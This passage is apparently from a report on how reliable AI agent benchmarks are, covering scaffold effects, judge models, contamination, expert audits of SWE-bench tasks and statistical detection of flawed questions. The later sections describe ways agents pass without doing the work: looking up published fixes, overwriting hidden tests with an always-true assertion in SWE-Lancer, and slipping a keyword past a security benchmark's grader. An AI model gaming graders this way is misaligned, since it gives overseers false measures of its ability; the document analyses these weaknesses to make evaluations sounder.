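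Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how often scaffolds change rankings in this way. They analysed 30,859 attempts on 22 agent benchmarks and split the variation in results into parts due to models, tasks, scaffolds and their combinations. The reliability of a model ranking is then

reliability = M / (M + MS/s + MT/t + R/(st))

Here *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *MS* is the variance from scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and *MT* is the corresponding variance for tasks. *R* is the remaining variance, *s* is the number of scaffolds and *t* is the number of tasks. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of scaffolds and tasks would give the same ranking.

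Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but doesn't change *MS*/*s*. If *MS* is half as large as *M*, reliability with one scaffold can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, no matter how many tasks are added. A second scaffold raises that limit to 0.80. On the real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would add at most 0.10 to reliability.

Rankings that treated each combination of model and scaffold as a complete product were very reliable (0.935 to 0.994). For the models by themselves, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard that is a good guide to which product to use can therefore be a poor guide to which model is better. The estimates for individual benchmarks are rough because nine of the 22 had results from only two or three scaffolds.

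*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) seems to point the other way. It estimates the average effect of each model and each scaffold across a collection of benchmarks. The models' effects covered a range of 45 points, five times the scaffolds' range of 9. But an average can hide large effects on individual models, such as the one on Devstral 2. A scaffold that helps one model by 15 points and hurts another by 15 has an average effect of zero. The range for models also depends on how many weak models are in the comparison. The two analyses are compatible if scaffolds differ little on average but suit particular models very differently.

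Evaluators differ on which scaffold to use. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running every model in one scaffold, Terminus-2, to keep the comparison fair. In its newsletter, Epoch considers a shared scaffold sufficient for comparing models but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the most that current systems can do. Tailoring a scaffold to each model risks tuning the scaffold to the benchmark.

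### METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR ran its first time-horizon tests on Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023. It moved to Inspect, an open-source platform from the UK AI Security Institute, for TH1.1. To isolate the effect of the move, METR compared five models on both platforms using only the TH1 tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon on Vivaria | On Inspect | Change | Success rates significantly different? |
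|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | −35% | Yes, higher on Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | +5% | No |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | −17% | Yes, higher on Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min | +34% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min | −7% | No |

Three horizons fell and two rose. The last column comes from paired t-tests, which take the difference in a model's success rate on each task and check whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, helped GPT-4o and o3 perform slightly better.

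Sonnet 4.5 had one of the largest changes in horizon, although its success rate did not change significantly. A few extra successes on longer tasks can move the fitted curve's 50% point a long way. The confidence intervals for each model's two horizons overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence that the platforms agree. The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which was the same on both platforms, so they overstate the noise in the comparison, a problem the paired tests avoid.

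METR also compared success rates by task instead of by model. The average was higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31. Only three of the differences were statistically significant, and METR saw no systematic pattern in the largest ones.

METR also ran three of the models on both platforms with the new task suite. o3's horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect, a rise of about 3% instead of the earlier 17% drop. Sonnet 3.7's horizon changed by one minute, and GPT-4o's fell from 6 minutes to 5. The earlier drop for o3 may have depended on a few particular tasks.

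These results support METR's view that the platform explains a fairly small part of the overall difference between TH1 and TH1.1 estimates. They are less helpful for individual models, whose estimates could shift by a third in either direction even on identical tasks. GPT-5, whose estimate rose 55% from TH1 to TH1.1, wasn't one of the five models compared.

### Epoch AI's new set-up for SWE-bench Verified

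On 12 February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and re-evaluated key models. It reports that performance improved "significantly". The models hadn't changed, so the old scores had understated what they could do on these tasks with a better setup.

Epoch made the three changes at the same time, and its changelog doesn't give scores from before and after the upgrade, so an outsider can't tell whether the models gained from better tools, more reliable environments or a larger token limit. The difference matters because repairing a broken environment removes false failures, while a larger token limit lets an agent attempt tasks it previously had no chance to finish. Anthropic could separate two such effects in its memory experiment because it changed one limit in steps.

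Epoch sensibly gave the new set-up a new major version number, and its graph shows only results from that version onwards by default. A graph that mixed old and new results would have shown an improvement in February caused by the new set-up rather than by better models.

### Two judges for the same answers

An experiment that changes only the grader is unusually clean because the agent or model doesn't need to run again. Both graders score the same answers, so luck during the attempts can't affect the comparison.

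*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) compares two judge models on the same answers to problems from Omni-MATH-2, the researchers' revised version of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. Omni-MATH-2 isn't an agent benchmark, but some agent benchmarks also use language models as judges. Five models answered the 4,181 problems that the researchers considered suitable for automatic grading. Omni-Judge, a small model trained for the original benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then each checked the answers against the reference solutions.

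| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | +1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | +6.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | +5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | +4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro moved from third place to first. The judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12.0 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi 3.9 points higher. In this situation, one shared set of error rates can't correct every model's score.

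To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the benchmark was at fault, usually because the reference answer was wrong or incomplete. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, usually because it failed to recognise that two expressions were equal. In one problem, the reference gave the height of a cone as 1/2 + √93/6, and Omni-Judge rejected the answer (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

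GPT-5's results also show how a small difference in scores can hide many grading errors. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by only 1.06 points, or about 44 answers, but the judges disagreed on 338 answers. Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. Since the audit found Omni-Judge wrong in nearly all the disagreements, it probably failed many correct answers and passed many incorrect ones, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the total.

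The scores show little sign that GPT-5 mini favours OpenAI's models, since switching to it as the judge helped Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude much more than GPT-5. A more serious limitation is that the mathematicians reviewed only answers on which the judges disagreed, so they couldn't find answers that both judges had misgraded.

Such answers certainly exist among the problems the researchers had set aside as unsuitable. Of 61 problems that originally came with an image, GPT-5 correctly replied to 28 that it lacked the information to solve them. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses incorrect, and Omni-Judge marked 27 incorrect. A better judge therefore doesn't fix a broken problem, and it can even apply a bad reference answer more strictly. One problem asked for all pairs of whole numbers with a certain property, and the reference listed only four. GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family.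 GPT-5 mini marked this answer incorrect because it disagreed with the reference, while Omni-Judge accepted it, though for the wrong reason.

### Planted leaks and fresh tests

Contamination is harder to study this way because evaluators can't remove a memory from a finished model, but researchers can deliberately train a model on test items. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on a mixture of Wikipedia and labelled test items, then compared performance on items the models had seen with performance on items they hadn't. In some cases the models did better on the items they had seen, but in others they memorised the items without doing any better on them.

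In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) varied how often a test item appeared in training, up to 144 times. Leaks could raise scores, but the gain could disappear if the model then trained on enough other text. Both experiments show cause and effect because the researchers controlled the exposure. However, they used small models and short questions, so the size of the effect may be very different for a large model repairing software. The finding that a model can have seen a test item without scoring higher on it does carry over.

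Researchers can run a new parallel test on models that have already been released. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, a popular school arithmetic benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, while many of the leading ones showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which links exposure to GSM8k with higher scores on it. The method requires the two sets to be equally hard, since a harder new set would lower any model's score.

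Newer coding tests continually refresh their tasks but aren't designed for such a close match. According to AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results*, the February 2026 edition of SWE-rebench drew on problems reported in 46 software projects between 2 January and 1 March 2026. The top six models were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but almost 6 points apart on the fresh problems. AI Productivity attributes the difference to contamination.

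Leaked answers are one possible reason, since they help weaker models more and so narrow the gaps between scores. But the fresh problems also come from different projects and may be harder, which would widen the gaps between models that had scored close together near the top of an easier test. SWE-rebench also changed its limits on the agents in the same update. The comparison would be much more convincing if the fresh problems matched the old ones in difficulty, as GSM1k's were meant to match GSM8k's.

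### Answers that an agent can look up

Copying during a test is easier to study than contamination, because researchers can run the same model with and without access to the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined runs on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Cursor then hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

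Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87.1 points, but its score fell by only 14 points when it could no longer retrieve them. If the whole drop came from tasks where it had looked up the answer, the model could still solve about three quarters of those tasks without help. Counting every copied solution as a failure would therefore greatly underestimate the model's ability. The drop may even overstate how much copying raised the score, because restricting internet access can also block documentation that an agent has good reason to read.

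### Evidence of exposure in released models

In a February 2026 analysis, OpenAI tested whether models from three developers had memorized material from SWE-bench Verified. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their replies. Another model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. Because GPT-5 had the reference solution, OpenAI also checked that it hadn't given the details away. All three models reproduced parts of the original fixes or task descriptions closely enough to show that they had seen at least some of the material in training.

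This is strong evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report what share of the tasks each model remembered or how many more tasks it passed as a result. Questioning a model persistently until it recalls a fix is also very different from a normal test, in which the agent gets a bug report and no hint that it has seen the fix before. As the BERT experiment showed, a model may remember test data without scoring higher because of it.

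GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If leaked answers explained all 31 successes, they would have added 6.2 percentage points to a score out of 500 tasks. But some may have been lucky guesses or tasks that OpenAI misjudged. OpenAI also says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't say how much more likely. Even a measured difference wouldn't necessarily show that seeing the problems helped, because the problems that appear most often in training data might also be the easiest.

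### METR's private tasks

METR could make a more direct comparison because most of its tasks have never been public. Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 are public, and in its March 2026 analysis METR recalculated the time horizons without them. For most models the 50% time horizon rose or fell by no more than 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

METR doubts that this difference is a sign of a leak, although it looks like one. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. Most of the difference came from tasks in RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks in which the agent tries to make something work as well as possible, such as speeding up a program. METR's own simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised those tasks, and the model also does well on other tasks of this type.

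The fall came from very few tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one RE-Bench task where the previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the horizon of a model near the limit of the suite.

The comparison can't show whether a leak explains Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public. Removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task, so a model that is unusually good at this kind of research would do worse even if it had never seen any of them. Anthropic's statement and METR's checks make a leak less likely, but neither is a controlled test. A better test would use new private tasks of the same kind and difficulty. If Opus 4.6 did as well on those, a leak would be unlikely to explain its estimate.

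## Expert audits of failed and passed tasks

To judge whether a particular task is fair, someone who knows the software has to read the task, its hidden tests and preferably some of the attempts. Experiments that change one condition at a time can't show this, though they can show that scores depend on memory limits or scaffolds. Reading tasks this way takes a lot of expert time, so auditors usually examine only part of a benchmark, and the flaw rate they report depends heavily on which part they chose.

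### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It had already screened the tasks in 2024, when three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

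OpenAI's new audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem a reviewer raised. They concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them nearly impossible for any model or person to solve.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the code that the task didn't specify. In 26, the tests were too wide because they checked for features that the task didn't mention. The other 7 had miscellaneous problems.

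A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has a typical narrow test. A user reports that Pyreverse, the part of Pylint that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignores type hints, and asks for the diagram to show `a : String`. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a helper function that the project's own fix added but the user's report doesn't mention. An agent that fixes the diagrams perfectly still fails if its helper function has another name, because the test file can't load.

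One SymPy task has tests that are too wide. The project's developers had fixed three bugs in the function `nthroot_mod` with a single change. The task describes only one of them, in which the function leaves zero out of its list of roots, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

### Why the estimates differ

Earlier estimates of the benchmark's flaws were much lower. In June 2025, Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions to the public leaderboard had solved. They inspected 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and also applying it to tasks that only one or two of the submissions solved gives 10%. They had deliberately judged strictly, so they put the true rate between 5% and 10%.

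METR found an even lower rate while studying whether software projects would accept AI-written code. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 31 patches that had failed SWE-bench's tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of those tasks.

| Review | What the reviewers examined | Result | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
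| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve | 82 flawed (59.4%) | At least 16.4% |
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that five top submissions all failed | 14 invalid (35%) | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| METR | 31 failed patches on 27 tasks, not chosen at random | A valid patch rejected on 1 task (3.7%) | No estimate |

Much of the disagreement comes from the rates having different denominators. OpenAI's 82 tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is about two to three times Brand and Denain's estimate rather than six to twelve times. The 16.4% is a minimum, because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks. But o3 solved those consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject every reasonable solution.

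The remaining difference probably comes more from the reviewers than from the sampling. Brand and Denain chose tasks that all five submissions had failed, while OpenAI's sample included tasks that o3 solved some of the time. Impossible tasks should therefore be more common in Brand and Denain's sample, yet they rejected a smaller share. OpenAI had at least six people review each task, and a flag from any one of them triggered a second check, so its reviewers had more chances to notice a problem. Contamination could also have contributed, because if one of the five submissions passed a flawed task using a memorized solution, that task would be missing from Brand and Denain's sample.

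OpenAI's engineers judged whether a task's tests could reject good work, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular rejected patch was good enough to accept. A flawed test also fails bad patches, and a patch that fixes the bug may still be too untidy to accept. Both effects lower METR's rate, which is also based on only 27 patches. Even if METR had chosen the tasks at random, the 95% Wilson interval for 1 in 27 would run from about 1% to 18%. The patches came from a pilot and a later check, so the 3.7% is weak evidence that false failures are rare.

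### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. In July, it published an audit of that benchmark too. This time it screened the dataset with an automated filter instead of starting with tasks that were hard for one model. The filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 tasks in two separate ways.

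In one review, agents based on OpenAI's Codex read each project's code, ran the tests and examined how earlier attempts had failed. They did this several times for each task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five software engineers judged each task from its prompt, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

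The flaws fell into four main types:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Misleading prompts** point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests, as in the two-space task.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.

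Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other flaws mainly cause false failures. The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. These tests may be harder to spot because a reviewer has to imagine a wrong solution that would still pass.

The true number of broken tasks could be higher or lower than the reviews indicate. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so some of those may also be broken. The engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had marked as suspicious, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without telling the reviewers would have helped measure both problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-Bench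 Pro.

### Scores above the apparent ceiling

Models' scores provide a check on these counts. If the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% over five trials, according to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the model's system card (Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model).

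SWE-Bench Pro shows the same conflict. OpenAI's two counts imply ceilings of 72.6% and 65.9%, but its audit cites a best score of 80.3%.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, agent-assisted review | SWE-Bench Pro, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if every flawed task is impossible | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Ceiling if tasks with low-coverage tests are passable | Not applicable | 76.7% | 75.4% |
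| High score | 93.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

Weak tests explain part of the conflict on SWE-Bench Pro. A low-coverage test makes a task easier to pass, so it shouldn't lower the ceiling. Treating those tasks as passable raises the two ceilings to 76.7% and 75.4% and nearly removes the difference between the reviews. A model that passed every other task would then need to pass only 15–20% of the remaining flawed tasks to reach 80.3%.

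The conflict on SWE-bench Verified is much larger, and weak tests can't explain most of it because OpenAI faulted nearly all of the 82 tasks for demanding too much. Mythos Preview must have passed at least about 52 of these flawed tasks (63%), and more if it failed any of the other 418. A smaller task set doesn't explain the score either, because Epoch AI reports that later Anthropic releases used all 500 tasks. Epoch notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477, which could raise the ceiling to 87.6% if all 23 missing tasks were flawed.

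Leaked solutions could easily explain how a model passes a test that requires a name the task doesn't mention. OpenAI questioned earlier models and found that they had seen some of the benchmark's solutions, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Mythos Preview wasn't among the models it questioned. According to the notes in *Section 6*, contamination doesn't explain Mythos Preview's gains, because SWE-bench pass rates stayed stable when Anthropic applied a memorisation filter at different thresholds.

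This is useful evidence about Mythos Preview's lead over other models, but it can't settle the question of the ceiling, because removing tasks that a model passes has little effect on a score already close to 100%. If the model had passed 52 flawed tasks from memory and a perfect filter removed all of them, its score on the remaining 448 tasks would be about 93.2%, almost the same as before.

Cursor's experiment on SWE-Bench Pro provides more direct evidence that access to solutions affects scores. Restricting access to the fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, which is from well above the adjusted ceilings to just below them. We would expect this drop if the model had been passing flawed tasks by looking up the fixes.

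Guessing probably also accounts for some passes. OpenAI acknowledges that a model might happen to name a function `get_annotation`, a natural name for a function that reads type annotations. An agent that cleans up all of `nthroot_mod` could also fix the two bugs that the task didn't mention. However, Mythos Preview's score is an average over five trials, so a few lucky guesses in one run wouldn't be enough to explain it.

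Some of the flags may overstate the problem. OpenAI selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which can include tasks that it solved in half its runs, and those can't be impossible. A stronger model may also use the surrounding code to work out requirements that a reviewer considered unstated. Brand and Denain give an example of a strict judgement from their own review. They counted a task as invalid because its tests checked negative minutes as well as the negative hours mentioned in the bug report, although a careful programmer might well handle both.

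For SWE-bench Verified, the most plausible main explanations are that models had seen leaked solutions or that reviewers overstated the tasks' flaws. The total score can't distinguish between these, but results for each flagged task would help. If the flagged tasks a model passed mostly had guessable requirements, the reviewers were probably too harsh. If the model repeatedly produced arbitrary names or exact warning messages that appeared nowhere in the prompt or code, it had almost certainly seen the solutions.

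Until someone separates these explanations, the flaw count isn't a safe basis for correcting scores. Dividing the 93.9% score by the supposed ceiling of 83.6% gives an impossible 112%. A Hacker News commenter asked whether the audited tasks were unrepresentative or the score was suspect. In the same discussion, a co-creator of SWE-bench accepted the score and called the benchmark saturated, meaning it has little room left to measure improvement.

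The ceiling also affects estimates derived from the score. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. The implied 50% time horizon rose from 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8%, to 34.4 hours for Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. The commenter had never published the method because, without a known ceiling, the horizons "could really be anything".

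### Maintainers' reviews of passing patches

The METR study that included the 31 failed patches mainly looked for the opposite error, patches that passed SWE-bench's tests but should have failed. Of the study's 296 AI patches, 265 had passed. Four active maintainers reviewed these passing patches. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mid-2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

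The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, much as they normally would, and accepted each one or requested changes. They knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but METR didn't tell them who or what had written each one. To see how strict and consistent the reviews were, METR also included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

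METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept on 34% of tasks is reported at 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their SWE-bench scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

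The standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap because METR treats the 68% baseline as exact. The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and its Wilson interval runs from about 54% to 80%. METR's two gaps imply an average SWE-bench score of about 58% and an average unadjusted acceptance rate of about 23%, so the adjusted gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 54% and about 29 with a baseline of 80%. The gap is clear at either end of that range, and the adjusted gap also appeared in each of the three projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

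The evidence about progress over time is weaker. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than SWE-bench scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The study therefore supports the claim that tests overstated how often these models wrote code a project could use, but not that this problem is growing.

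Many of the rejected patches weren't false passes. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, broke something else, or had code that was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that leaves the reported bug in place should have failed the tests, but one that fixes the bug in an awkward style meets SWE-bench's requirements, even if a project wouldn't accept it yet. The maintainers also rejected almost a third of the human patches, all of which had been good enough in practice.

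The half that maintainers would reject is therefore best read as a gap between passing tests and producing acceptable code, not as an estimate of the false-pass rate. METR's breakdown shows an improvement that isn't visible in the acceptance rate alone. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, that rate hardly changed, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now had poor code quality as their only problem.

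METR also asked maintainers how far each patch had come towards being acceptable. It counted a patch as successful if the maintainer put its progress at 80% or more, a standard that about 85% of the human patches met. The adjusted scores were again roughly half the SWE-bench scores, so final polishing doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. But progress towards acceptance includes code quality, so this measure doesn't isolate false passes either.

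The agents also had only one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, whereas people usually revise their code after comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable patches, and it expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

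METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that had failed SWE-bench's tests, so in its main comparison the review could lower a model's score but not raise it. METR found similar results when it corrected for the 1 in 27 rate of wrongly rejected patches, but that rate is very uncertain. METR also defended the assumption by noting that people had screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, but OpenAI's audit makes that screening look less reliable.

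The choice of grader has a large effect on time horizons. Using rough estimates of how long SWE-bench tasks take people, METR calculated a 50% time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 of about 50 minutes when tests decided success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. The tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths for precise estimates, but METR considers the large difference between the two horizons reliable. The tests measure whether a patch works, while the maintainers judge whether their project would accept it, so neither figure is simply a correction of the other.

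### False passes in other agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues searched for false passes more directly, by examining benchmarks' tasks and graders for ways to pass without doing the work. They collected common problems into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers whether tasks test the intended ability, whether graders recognise success correctly, and whether a benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. They applied it to ten widely used benchmarks and found problems with the tasks in seven, with the grading in seven, and with the reporting in all ten.

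| Benchmark | Weakness | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks pass an agent that does nothing, and others pass one that prints the whole database | An agent can score 40% this way |
| KernelBench (graphics processor code) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
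| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and a judge model accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Real websites changed and broke the grader's checks | 28 points too low for one agent |

SWE-Lancer stores its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone can list and overwrite the archive's files without the password. An agent can therefore pass by replacing a test with a statement that is always true, such as `assert 1 == 1`.

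The effects in the table measure different things. SWE-Lancer's 100% is the score an agent could get by cheating, and doesn't show that any published score was wrong. KernelBench's 31 points are stronger evidence of an actual bias, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that an AI system had already produced. They also found both errors that raise scores and errors that lower them. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions.

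Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit security holes in web applications. One attack extracts information from a database by sending queries that use the command `SLEEP` to delay the response if a guess is right. The grader only checked whether `SLEEP` appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated performance by 32.5%.

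In trial attacks, agents passed one type every time, which revealed another shortcut. The task was to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves because it was on their network. Blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Both repairs removed ways to pass without the intended attack, so the lower scores are easier to trust than a drop caused by replacing tasks.

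For SWE-bench Verified, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that agents passed 5.2% of tasks with incorrect patches. Correcting for weak tests changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions. METR's maintainers would reject a much larger share, half of passing patches, but the 5.2% counts tasks instead of patches and doesn't penalise poor style. The 5.2% may still be too low. Brand and Denain point out that the benchmark runs only the test files changed by the original fix, and other researchers found patches that broke other tests in a project's full test suite.

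### Using models' answers to find suspect questions

Reading every task takes a lot of work, so auditors need a way to decide which tasks to read first. Zhu and colleagues suggest checking for odd results, such as agents consistently failing an easy task. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) turn that idea into a statistical method. They tested it on question-and-answer benchmarks, but it needs only a table of which models passed which questions.

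The method starts from the common practice of summarising a model's performance with a single average score. If that average contains all the information the answers give about a model's ability, and answers to different questions are independent once ability is known, then the results must follow the Rasch model:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(z − θ))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. More importantly, a more able model has a better chance than a less able one on every question.

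Two testable predictions follow. Models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer any other question correctly, and success on each question should correlate with a higher total score. If better models tend to get a question wrong and weaker ones tend to get it right, the question probably has a flaw, such as a wrong answer key.

Truong and colleagues measure this in three ways. The item-total correlation compares success on one question with the total score. The scalability coefficient compares how strongly a question is related to all the others with what chance would produce. The tetrachoric correlation assumes that a continuous ability lies behind each right or wrong answer and estimates how closely the abilities behind two questions are related. The method averages each question's tetrachoric correlations with all the others, and a human expert reviews the questions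 with the lowest averages first.

One flagged question, from the arithmetic benchmark GSM8k, asks for the total cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted the correct answer when written as "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models that copied the notation in the question failed. Another, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, asks for a story about a scheming "bird" in the technology industry, using the word as slang for a woman. Models that misinterpreted the slang wrote about actual birds and scored better because their stories avoided the harmful stereotype the question was testing for.

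Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. They confirmed flaws in 84% of the questions from one benchmark and in fewer from each of the others. On GSM8k, the expert also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier human revision had missed.

The 84% confirmation rate shows that the method can guide reviewers well, but how much work it saves depends on how common flaws are. On GSM8k, the earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, or about 9%. When Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 questions and also counted grading errors, they found about 30 invalid. A reviewer reading GSM8k questions at random would have found plenty of flaws without any statistics. The confirmation rate also doesn't show how many flawed questions the method missed. In the GSM8k tests, each of the three statistics missed some flawed questions, and they flagged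 different ones.

A perfectly sound question can look suspicious if a benchmark tests more than one ability. Truong and colleagues examine this with a model that has several skills. The correlation between questions *j* and *k* then has approximately the same sign as

λⱼᵀ Σ λₖ

where each *λ* lists how much a question depends on each skill, and *Σ* describes how the skills vary together across models. If every skill helps and models that are good at one tend to be good at the others, the result can't be negative. It can become negative if models that are better at one skill tend to be worse at another.

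Suppose a coding benchmark has 90 web development tasks and 10 numerical tasks, all fair. Half the models pass 80% of the web tasks and 30% of the numerical ones, for a total of 75%. The other half pass 50% of the web tasks and 70% of the numerical ones, for a total of 52%. The numerical tasks look suspicious because the models with lower totals do better on them. If the maintainers delete all 10, the scores become 80% and 50%, and the gap grows from 23 points to 30. The deletion does not make the benchmark more accurate, and it removes the only tasks that measured numerical programming.

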